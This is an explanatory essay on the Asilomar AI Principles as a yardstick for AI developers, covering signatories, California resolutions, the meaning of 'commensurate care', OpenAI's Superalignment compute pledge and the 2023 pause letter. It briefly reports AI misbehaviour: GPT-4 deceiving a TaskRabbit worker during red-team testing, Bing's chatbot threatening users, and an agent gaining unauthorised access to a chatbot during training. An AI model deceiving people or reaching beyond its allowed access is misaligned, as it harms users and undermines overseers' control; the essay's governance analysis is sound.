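# The Asilomar AI Principles as a Standard for Judging AI Developers

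## What the 2017 principles say and who signed them

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on them in January 2017, and the organiser put them online for anyone to sign. Leaders of several AI companies added their names. Critics have since used the principles to judge those companies' conduct, most visibly in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems quoted one of them. Whether that use is fair depends partly on what the principles ask for and who agreed to them.

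The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, organised the conference. It works to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale risks. FLI also published the 2023 letter, the best-known appeal to the principles, and now issues the AI Safety Index, which regularly grades AI companies on their safety practices.

### How the conference produced the text

The conference, a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for FLI grant holders. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) shows that AI developers had a large part in the conference, and they thus helped to make the standard that others would later apply to them. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind gave talks, as did Yann LeCun of Facebook. Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on the scientific organising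 committee. Elon Musk spoke on a panel and was one of five sponsors.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began drafting the principles before the conference, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage it, and looked for overlap to reduce the list to a set of principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list, improving some principles, adding others, and in several cases writing competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

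The 90% threshold probably shaped the wording. A sentence that nine in ten researchers, executives, lawyers and philosophers will accept is unlikely to contain a number, a deadline or the name of an enforcer, since each gives somebody a reason to object. This is an inference, because FLI's account does not list the rejected versions, so it doesn't show whether the attendees turned down more specific language or never saw any. The 90% also covers only the people who attended, which matters for the later complaint that the process was closed.

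### What the 23 principles contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. "Research Issues" (principles 1 to 5) covers the aim and funding of research, contact with policymakers, and the culture among researchers. "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) is the longest and most varied part, and its topics include safety, privacy, the sharing of economic gains, and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23) deals with AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017.

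Five of the principles bear most directly on the conduct of AI developers:

- Principle 5, Race Avoidance: the teams that build AI systems should cooperate with one another so that none of them resorts to "corner-cutting on safety standards".
- Principle 6, Safety: AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they are in operation, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible".
- Principle 20, Importance: advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources".
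- Principle 21, Risks: the risks of AI systems, above all catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".
- Principle 23, Common Good: superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should "only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, not for one state or organisation.

Nineteen of the 23 principles use the mild verb "should". Principle 9, on the moral responsibility of designers and builders, uses neither "should" nor "must" and describes them as stakeholders. Only principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must", and what each requires is a matter of degree. Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty. Principle 21 depends on the word "commensurate", which no principle defines. Principle 22 requires "strict" safety and control measures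 for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in their quality or number. A developer could accept all three and still argue that its own measures were reasonable, commensurate and strict.

A second difficulty in holding a company to the principles is that most of them don't specify who must act. The subject of the sentence is usually the technology, its risks or its benefits, so the reader has to guess. Only Principle 5 instructs the teams that build AI systems, and it gives them a collective duty to cooperate. If two laboratories want to cooperate on safety standards and a third refuses, the principle doesn't specify what the first two are obliged to do.

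Signatories also interpreted the same principles differently, so a signature is weak evidence of how a person would apply any one of them. FLI published signatories' comments alongside its account of the drafting, and several qualify the principle under discussion. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19, which is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he was far more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it can be, and to prepare for that. On principle 20, Kay Firth-Butterfield, who then directed the group AI-Austin, thought that planning had to begin before AI became "advanced".

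### Who signed

FLI's page shows 5,720 signatures, 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from other people. The text of a California resolution in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives the same split. Older, smaller totals still circulate. The body of FLI's page gives an earlier count of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others.

The California text generously describes the 3,923 signatories as leaders in government, industry and academia, but FLI's page lets any visitor add a name. The page also gives a contact address for people who believe their signature is there by mistake. The total measures how widely the principles appealed, not how many signatories had any say over the development of AI.

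The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis and Musk among the signatories, along with Jeff Dean and Ray Kurzweil of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* also lists LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist.

It is less clear whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed. He attended the conference and sat on its panel on AI and law, but he was not among the eleven signatories, out of more than 3,800, whom FLI named in 2018. That omission doesn't show whether he signed, so his signature needs to be confirmed from the full list before anyone relies on it.

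Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were also at Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI and Clark as its strategy and communications director. Their attendance does not show that they signed the principles, and neither is among the signatories that FLI named in 2018. Both may have answered the final survey, but FLI reported only the overall level of support, so the results do not show which principles, if any, a given participant opposed.

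The table sets out the position for the companies that come up most often in arguments about the principles.

| Company | Did it exist in January 2017? | Link to the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as DeepMind | Hassabis signed |
| Google | Yes | Dean and Kurzweil signed |
| Meta | Yes, as Facebook | LeCun signed |
| Apple | Yes | Gruber signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Sutskever signed; Altman attended, signature unconfirmed |
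| xAI | No | Musk signed years before he launched the firm |
| Anthropic | No | Amodei and Clark attended while at OpenAI; signatures unconfirmed |
| Mistral | No | No founder on the attendance list; signatures unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | No | No founder on the attendance list; signatures unconfirmed |

### Why a signature does not bind an employer

Every link in the right-hand column is to a person. FLI asked visitors to show support by "adding your own signature", and no clause in the principles commits a signatory to anything on behalf of an organisation. In general, an individual can legally bind a company only when acting on its behalf and with actual or apparent authority. A research director who signs an open letter meets neither condition merely because the employer's name appears beside the signature. A chief executive comes closer, since outsiders may reasonably assume that a chief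 executive speaks for the firm. Even then, the firm can be bound only by a definite promise, and the 23 principles do not contain one.

Public debate tends to blur the distinction between a company signing the principles and its employees signing them. FLI wrote in 2018 that AI research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. Kevin Kiley, the California assemblyman who sponsored the first resolution on them, told Techwire that the "heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories". Both statements are about individuals, but people can easily repeat them as "Google signed". Nothing cited here shows that any company in the table adopted the principles through its board or in a published policy.

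Companies founded later have even weaker ties to the principles. Fortune (2023) reported in July 2023 that Musk had launched xAI, some six years after he endorsed the principles. A critic can fairly ask whether he runs xAI by them, but that question concerns his own consistency, since his co-founders and investors never agreed to anything in 2017. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, as long as the only evidence about its founders is that they attended the conference. Mistral and DeepSeek have no such personal link. Anyone may still judge these companies by the principles, but cannot accuse the companies themselves of breaking a commitment.

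### Endorsement, commitment and legal duty

Much confusion about the principles comes from treating three kinds of statement as one. The three differ in what they require and in what happens when someone doesn't meet them.

An endorsement is a signature under a general statement, with no stated duty to act by any date. An executive who signs Principle 6, on safety, endorses the idea that AI systems should be safe. A commitment is a named firm's promise to do something specific enough for outsiders to check, such as having outside testers examine each new model before release and publishing their findings. A legal duty is a requirement that a court or regulator can enforce, such as a statutory requirement to run those tests, with a fine for skipping them. It applies whether or not the company's executives signed the principles.

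A person who disregards a principle they endorsed risks being called a hypocrite, but can usually reply that the critic has misread a broad text. A firm that drops a commitment has to explain a visible gap between what it promised and what it did. Breaching a legal duty can bring a penalty.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, by then the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The statement is a single sentence that calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories' company titles appear beside their names, and two of the firms, Anthropic and xAI, are younger than the Asilomar principles. Signing was still only an endorsement, however senior the signatories, because the statement required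 no specific action from any firm.

### The California resolutions

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 in April. The Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), and it was filed with the Secretary of State on 7 September as Resolution Chapter 206. Neither house recorded a vote against it. Unlike the companies, the legislature acted as an institution and by its own formal procedure, so it can be called an endorser without qualification.

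In the adopted resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature reprints all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. The resolution did not make them law, and it contains no requirement for any developer or state agency and no penalty. Its only instruction is for the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the resolution's author. FLI welcomed the vote as a historic step and acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

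Five years later Assemblyman Josh Hoover tried to renew the gesture with a nearly identical measure, ACR 96. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the first hearing, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), repeats Hoover's observation that the principles are not legally binding. It also records that no organisation, including any AI company, had registered support or opposition. The companies had little reason to take a position, because the measure would have imposed no obligations on them.

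The committee approved ACR 96 by 10 votes to 0 in July 2023, and the full Assembly approved it by 74 to 0 on 14 August. The last action logged in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) is a referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and CalMatters lists the measure as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative record contains no Senate vote. So only the 2018 resolution counts as an act of the whole legislature.

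## Turning "commensurate care and resources" into a test

A critic who accuses a company of falling short of the Asilomar principles has to decide what they require of a developer, which California's legislators could avoid when they supported all 23. FLI made such an accusation in the pause letter of March 2023. It quoted principle 20, the Importance Principle, which calls for advanced AI to be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", and claimed that this level of planning and management was not happening. Whether that claim is true depends on what "commensurate" means. Principle 21, the Risks Principle, also uses the word, but neither principle defines it.

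Commensurate effort is effort in proportion to something. Before finding against a company, a judge must decide what the company's effort should be in proportion to, whose estimate of that quantity to use, what counts as effort, and how much is enough.

Principle 20 ties effort to the scale of the change, good or bad, that advanced AI could bring. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) reports that Guruduth Banavar, then a vice-president at IBM Research, strongly supported the principle with good changes in mind, predicting that AI working alongside people would help to solve problems in health, education and the environment. A company could therefore count a medical research programme as "care and resources" under principle 20, but not under principle 21, which covers only planning for risks and reducing them.

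### Doubts that researchers raised in 2017

In the months after the conference, FLI published a weekly series of articles in which researchers commented on individual principles. Several of these researchers supported a principle but doubted that anyone could apply it as written.

Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that he agreed with principle 21 in general but found it too ambiguous. "Commensurate" might refer to the probability of a harm, to the damage it would do, or to expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Lin warned that these readings could lead to different conclusions. Principle 21's phrase "expected impact" favours the expected-utility reading, since an expected value in statistics weights size by probability. But in ordinary English an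 expected impact is the one that people foresee, and principle 20 doesn't contain the phrase.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, objected to matching effort to the size of a risk. He argued that attention should instead be proportional to how useful it is likely to be. Some large risks leave little room for progress, so a smaller risk may deserve more work.

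Soares also noted that principle 21 leaves out two claims: that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risk whenever possible, and that many methods of building superhuman AI, including the default ones, carry such a risk. A rule that only requires proportionate precautions lets a company keep building a dangerous system as long as it spends enough on them. If both of Soares's claims are true, a critic could fault the company for building the system by the default methods at all, whatever its safety budget, unless the company had no way to avoid it.

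His suggested rewording warns that machines that learn and plan at least as well as people pose an enormous global accident risk if developers mishandle them. It calls for "extraordinary care", and for enough trust between research groups that nobody feels pressed to cut corners. This is stricter than the adopted text because it sets a high level of care without first asking a company to estimate the odds. But it isn't much easier to test, since people can disagree about what counts as extraordinary care just as they can about commensurate care.

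Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who was then a guest professor at the Technical University of Berlin, had a different complaint about principle 20. He said that any society-changing technology could replace "advanced AI" in the sentence, and he named the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire. If he is right, the principle gives AI developers no special duty. That weakens it as a standard for them, but it also lets someone judging an AI company borrow from other fields, for example by comparing the company's precautions with those of an aircraft maker. The comparison is limited because engineers can estimate how often airliners fail from a long record of flights, and no such record exists for losing control of an advanced AI system.

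Dan Weld was happy to endorse principle 21 but uneasy about what he took to be its premise, that AI systems have a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He worried more about people foolishly deploying narrow systems, which do one kind of task. His example was Knight Capital's automated trading system, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes although it was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He thought the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it has the power to do and what constrains it.

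Roman Yampolskiy, interviewed for the same article, thought nothing could matter more than avoiding the extermination of humanity, and that even a small probability of it matters greatly when multiplied by the number of people it would affect. If a company spent most of its safety budget on making a medical system explain its recommendations, Weld might judge that it met the principle while Yampolskiy might judge that it didn't. Principle 21 does not specify whose estimate of the risk to use.

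### A worked example

Suppose a company faces two risks. Risk A is a rare catastrophe with a 1% probability and a loss of 1,000,000 if it happens. Risk B is a common failure with a 20% probability and a loss of 10,000. The losses could be in dollars or lives, as long as both use the same unit. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected loss of 10,000 for A and 2,000 for B.

Suppose also that the next unit of safety spending would cut A's expected loss by 0.5% (50) and B's by 10% (200). The table shows how the company would divide its safety budget under each reading if it did so in strict proportion.

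| Effort in proportion to | Risk A | Risk B | A's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Damage | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Expected loss | 10,000 | 2,000 | 83% |
| Usefulness of the next unit (Soares) | 50 | 200 | 20% |

A company that spent 20% of its budget on the catastrophe would follow Soares's rule exactly. That is four times the share based on probability alone, but far less than the share based on damage or expected loss. A critic and the company could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the company had broken principle 21.

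Soares's rule also favours B when the budget is small and A when it is large. Suppose each further unit removes 10% of the remaining expected loss from B, or 0.5% of that from A. The gains from working on B shrink quickly, from 200 to 180 to 162. The fourteenth unit spent on B still averts slightly more than the 50 averted by a first unit on A, but a fifteenth would avert only about 46, so the company should turn to A. If it always chose the more useful option, it would spend 82 of its first 100 units on A and 18 on B. To apply the rule, an outsider would need to know how well each kind of safety work performs at each level of spending, which the company itself may not know.

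Expected loss has its own problem when probabilities are tiny. Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone, with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80, about the toll of one serious transport accident. If extinction would also prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and each counts as a loss, the expected loss becomes 100 million lives. That is 1.25 million times as large, although the evidence about AI has not changed. The probability is also a guess. Nobody could distinguish one in a hundred million from one in a billion by experiment, yet using the lower probability would cut the expected loss by nine-tenths.

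Lin worried that numbers like these "might break the math", so a judge has reason not to rest a verdict on expected loss alone, but that doesn't justify ignoring remote catastrophes. Bart Selman of Cornell University, whom Conn also interviewed, was sure only that the risk was above zero and the possible impact very high, and concluded that at least part of the research community should take it seriously.

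### What outsiders can observe

Even a judge who has chosen a reading of the phrase needs evidence of what a company does. Outsiders can sometimes see its money, staff, computing power, delays and arrangements for outside review, though each of these can mislead.

Companies readily announce how much they will spend, but a total may cover many purposes. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the grants will support life science and health research, and efforts to limit AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. The total therefore doesn't show how much will go towards reducing risks from AI. In October 2025 the foundation had committed $25 billion to similar causes, without a time frame.

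Tax filings give firmer figures, but these are easy to misread. OpenAI's nonprofit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI incorporated its for-profit business. The work had probably moved to the new business rather than stopped. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told the outlet that the forms were poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable mission.

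Staff numbers have similar gaps. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI by August of that year, including the co-founder John Schulman. They followed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence and resigned in May. A list of departures is evidence of discontent, but it doesn't show how many replacements the company hired or how many employees it moved into safety work. A large team can also achieve little if managers refuse it the computing power it needs for experiments.

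A delay can be evidence of care, because it costs a company money and may lose it customers, but companies also delay for other reasons. In 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. It told TechCrunch that it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That statement doesn't establish whether the company acted out of caution or for another reason.

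In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. A company that pauses after an incident may be showing care or repairing the results of too little care earlier, and the length of the pause isn't enough to tell which.

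The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers may see and publish. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's pledge two months earlier to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may describe how these limits affected its work, and readers can check for that description before relying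 on a favourable report.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

AI research runs on computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. A company's split of compute between safety research and other work is a fair guide to its priorities if the two can be clearly separated, but often they can't. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour. OpenAI classes it as a technique for alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell.

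In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it was setting up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed the company to spending "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. This promise was unusually specific. Unlike Principle 20, it specified a company, a share of a resource, a purpose and a deadline of July 2027.

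The wording still left several things open. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post reported the promise as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". If a company has 100 units of compute in 2023 and 1,000 two years later, 20% of the original stock is 20 units, or 2% of the later total, while 20% of the later total is 200 units.

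The schedule was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Providing 20% a year would take four times as much computing in total as providing 5% a year. If OpenAI could leave most of the computing to the last year, nobody could prove a breach before 2027.

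Finally, OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem rather than for a particular team. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. It could argue that those teams' computing also counted towards the 20%.

There is fairly strong evidence that the team itself was short of compute. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. One disagreed with the others about when the trouble began, but not about the shortage. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond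 to Kahn's questions. By then it had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and was reassigning the roughly 25 remaining members.

In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that drew on internal OpenAI documents. The investigation reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That fits what Kahn's sources said, although the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people. A share of 1% or 2% also matches the first three years of the most lenient schedule, so the figure alone can't prove a breach.

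Altman restated the promise in August 2024 but changed its terms. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes his message that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes this as reaffirming the pledge after Leike's criticism. But the original announcement had treated work on the safety of current products, and on problems such as misuse and bias, as separate from the new team's research. Under the new wording, OpenAI could count that work toward the 20%. The 20% was also now a share of "the computing resources" rather than of the compute secured by July 2023, which could make the promised amount larger. A critic judging whether OpenAI kept its word therefore needs to specify which promise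 they mean.

Under the 2023 wording, the reporting shows that the main team working on the problem did not get 20%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI as a whole broke the promise, because other teams may have contributed and the four years run until July 2027. But OpenAI could keep the promise on the lenient schedule only by spending very heavily on superintelligence alignment in the final year. The *New Yorker* reports that an OpenAI representative, asked for an interview with researchers on existential safety, replied that this was "not, like, a thing". If that is accurate, such spending looks unlikely, though one representative's remark is weak evidence about a research budget. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the figures.

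A better promise would have specified these details in advance. OpenAI could have named a number of chip-hours for each year, listed the research topics that counted, and asked an outside auditor to publish the total. Critics would then not have needed to rely on anonymous sources.

### A minimum that every reading supports

The readings of "commensurate" conflict over how much effort is enough, so a fair judge should begin with a case where they agree. If a company publicly calls a risk from its own technology grave, it should have a written plan for that risk. The plan should describe how the harm could happen, what the company will do to prevent it, and who is responsible for each step. A company without such a plan falls short of principle 21 on any reading, and of principle 20 too, since both require planning.

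A grave risk justifies at least the small effort of writing a plan, whether resources should be proportional to probability, damage or expected loss. Soares's rule also supports writing one, because a company can't know where its attention would be useful until it has examined its options. If it finds that nothing would help, the plan can explain why. Weld's doubt about the premise doesn't apply, because the company itself has called the risk grave. Walsh's point isn't a problem either, since the same requirement would suit a maker of any dangerous technology.

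William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar minimum standard in an essay on the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks. He wrote that a developer needs at least a case that tries to evaluate the risk as thoroughly as possible before imposing significant risks on others. He also wanted people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision, and a commensurate benefit to justify any risk that isn't negligible.

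In November 2026 OpenAI itself proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would have to show "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. "Sufficient" raises the same difficulty as "commensurate", but OpenAI made it somewhat more definite by suggesting that the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor the models.

The minimum test has two weaknesses. A company could pass with a poor plan, so passing shows very little. FLI later tried to judge the quality of such plans as well, through its grades for existential safety. The test could also punish candour, because a company that never mentions a grave risk wouldn't need a plan to pass. A judge can partly correct for this by counting what a company's leaders have endorsed elsewhere. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk,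 so their companies can't reasonably claim they never regarded the risk as grave.

### Which principles a company could be shown to have broken

Some of the other principles are easier to test. Principle 7, Failure Transparency, holds that if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. If investigators had full access and still could not explain the harm, that would be direct evidence of a breach. But Weld pointed out that it is notoriously difficult to understand what deep neural networks have learned, so most developers would probably fail if "why" means a full account of a model's inner workings. A judge might instead accept a reliable account of what the system did and which safeguards failed.

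Principle 5, Race Avoidance, is harder to apply because the evidence is mostly private. Outsiders may need a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry to learn that a company cut corners. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, made a related point about Principle 4, on research culture. She called cooperation and transparency a nice ideal but warned that some organisations, including governments, might not practise them (Conn, 2017, *Susan Schneider Interview*).

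| Principle | Could a critic show a breach? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Sometimes | Internal records that a company skipped a safety check to beat a rival, or refused a workable offer to cooperate on standards |
| 6, Safety | Yes, for serious failures | A dangerous fault in a working system, or a feasible safety check that the company never ran |
| 7, Failure Transparency | Yes | A harm whose cause investigators can't find despite full access |
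| 20, Importance | Only in extreme cases | No written plan for a change or risk that the company itself calls profound or grave |
| 21, Risks | Only in extreme cases | No written plan for a risk that the company itself calls grave, or a plan that it never carried out |
| 23, Common Good | Rarely | A contract or charter that reserves the benefits of superintelligence for one state or organisation |

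## How the 2023 pause letter quoted a principle against developers

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI quoted only one of the 23 Asilomar principles, principle 20 (the Importance Principle), although a critic can prove a breach of it only in extreme cases. Principle 5, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, would have better suited the letter's complaint about a race between labs. But to use it, FLI would have needed evidence that a particular lab had cut corners.

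### The argument step by step

In the second sentence of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quoted principle 20 in full, without its number or quotation marks, and credited it to the "widely-endorsed Asilomar AI Principles". FLI then claimed that "this level of planning and management is not happening", and that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. Two paragraphs later, it presented its demand for a pause as a conclusion, beginning with "Therefore".

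As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it and manage it with commensurate care and resources (principle 20).
2. The systems that labs are about to train are advanced AI in this sense.
3. Labs are not planning for these systems or managing them with commensurate care.
4. Developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.
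5. Nobody has that confidence about systems more powerful than GPT-4.
6. Therefore labs should stop training such systems for at least six months.

The letter calls the principles "widely-endorsed", which fairly describes their popularity. Those endorsements add less to the case against the labs, because lab staff had signed only as individuals. Still, a lab can't dismiss a sound principle merely because the lab never signed it.

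Whether the next systems would be "advanced AI" is also debatable. Principle 20 is in the section on longer-term issues, so FLI had to show that the longer term had arrived. It wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited two papers on GPT-4, one by OpenAI and one by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Both companies had an interest in making GPT-4 look impressive. But a weaker claim would have been enough. People have to plan for a system before it exists, so principle 20 applies to a lab as soon as its next system might be advanced.

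### The evidence that care was lacking

FLI's central accusation, that labs were not taking commensurate care, has the least support in the letter. FLI gave no figures for safety budgets, staff or computing power, and named no test that a lab had skipped. A footnote lists twelve books and papers, but FLI cited them for the risks of AI, not for how companies were handling those risks. Another footnote cites press coverage of Altman and Hassabis acknowledging the risks or urging caution. This coverage shows that both men saw a danger and that their companies therefore needed a written plan for it, but not that the companies lacked one.

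OpenAI did have something like a plan. In early 2023 it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The statement warns of misuse, "drastic accidents" and social disruption. OpenAI said it would release its systems gradually, to learn from each one, and develop better techniques for steering them. It also said that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail on audits later that year. The statement doesn't specify who at OpenAI is responsible for any of these steps. The plan is thin, which is consistent with FLI's complaint about the level of planning, but FLI never explained where the plan fell short.

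The claim that nobody could understand or reliably control the systems is more serious, but it concerns results, and Principle 20 requires only care and resources. A lab could spend half its budget on understanding its models and still not understand them, because the problem is hard.

The speed of releases would have been more concrete evidence. A few weeks before the letter, Scott Alexander pointed out in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 soon. If OpenAI wanted society to adapt gradually, he argued, it would wait after each release until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could. He thought nobody believed this had happened, and Bing's chatbot had already threatened some of its users.

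FLI gave more examples nine days after the letter, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One came from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, which described how testers could prompt the model to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual help, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The example shows that GPT-4 could deceive people, but also that OpenAI took some care, because it let testers look for such behaviour and published what they found.

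FLI's accusation may well have been true, but the letter doesn't establish it. The letter made no specific charge for a lab to rebut, and because "commensurate" can be read in several ways, a lab that disagreed could choose a reading it satisfied.

### From too little care to a pause

Even if the accusation was true, Principle 20 wouldn't require a pause, because a lab could start taking enough care while it continued training larger models. It could, for example, double its safety staff or bring in outside reviewers.

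OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase, and a pause is only one way to increase it. A lab that makes one unit of safety progress for every four units of capability progress can double the ratio by making two units of safety progress or by cutting capability progress to two. Principle 20 doesn't favour either method. A pause is the better choice if money can't speed up safety work much, for example because few qualified auditors exist or because researchers need time to understand existing models. FLI asked labs and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which suggests that it had something like this argument in mind, but it didn't state it.

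OpenAI had a reason to prefer the other method. It wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, so a halt in capabilities might slow safety research too. FLI's pause would have left GPT-4 available for study, which weakens this objection. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the safety researchers Alexander spoke to already had plenty of work to do on existing models. They could probably have done better work on more advanced ones, but not overwhelmingly better.

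The letter's second paragraph contains the premise that connects too little care to a pause. FLI wrote there that developers should build powerful AI only once "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks, and that this confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Principle 20 also requires more as the stakes rise, but it requires more effort, while the letter requires more confidence before anyone builds the system. Under the letter's rule, a lab with a generous safety budget would still have to stop if it couldn't show that its next model was safe.

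The 2023 letter's rule is much stricter than what the participants at Asilomar agreed to in 2017, and FLI cited no source for it. Nate Soares, who signed the letter, had complained in 2017 that principle 21 omitted any duty to avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk. The letter's rule comes close to that duty. It may be right, but a lab could consistently accept principle 20 and reject the letter's rule.

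FLI also didn't say who has to be confident. It wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", so a company's own assurance would not be enough. It wanted outside experts to audit the safety protocols and governments to set up new regulators, but it didn't say which of them would decide whether a system could go ahead.

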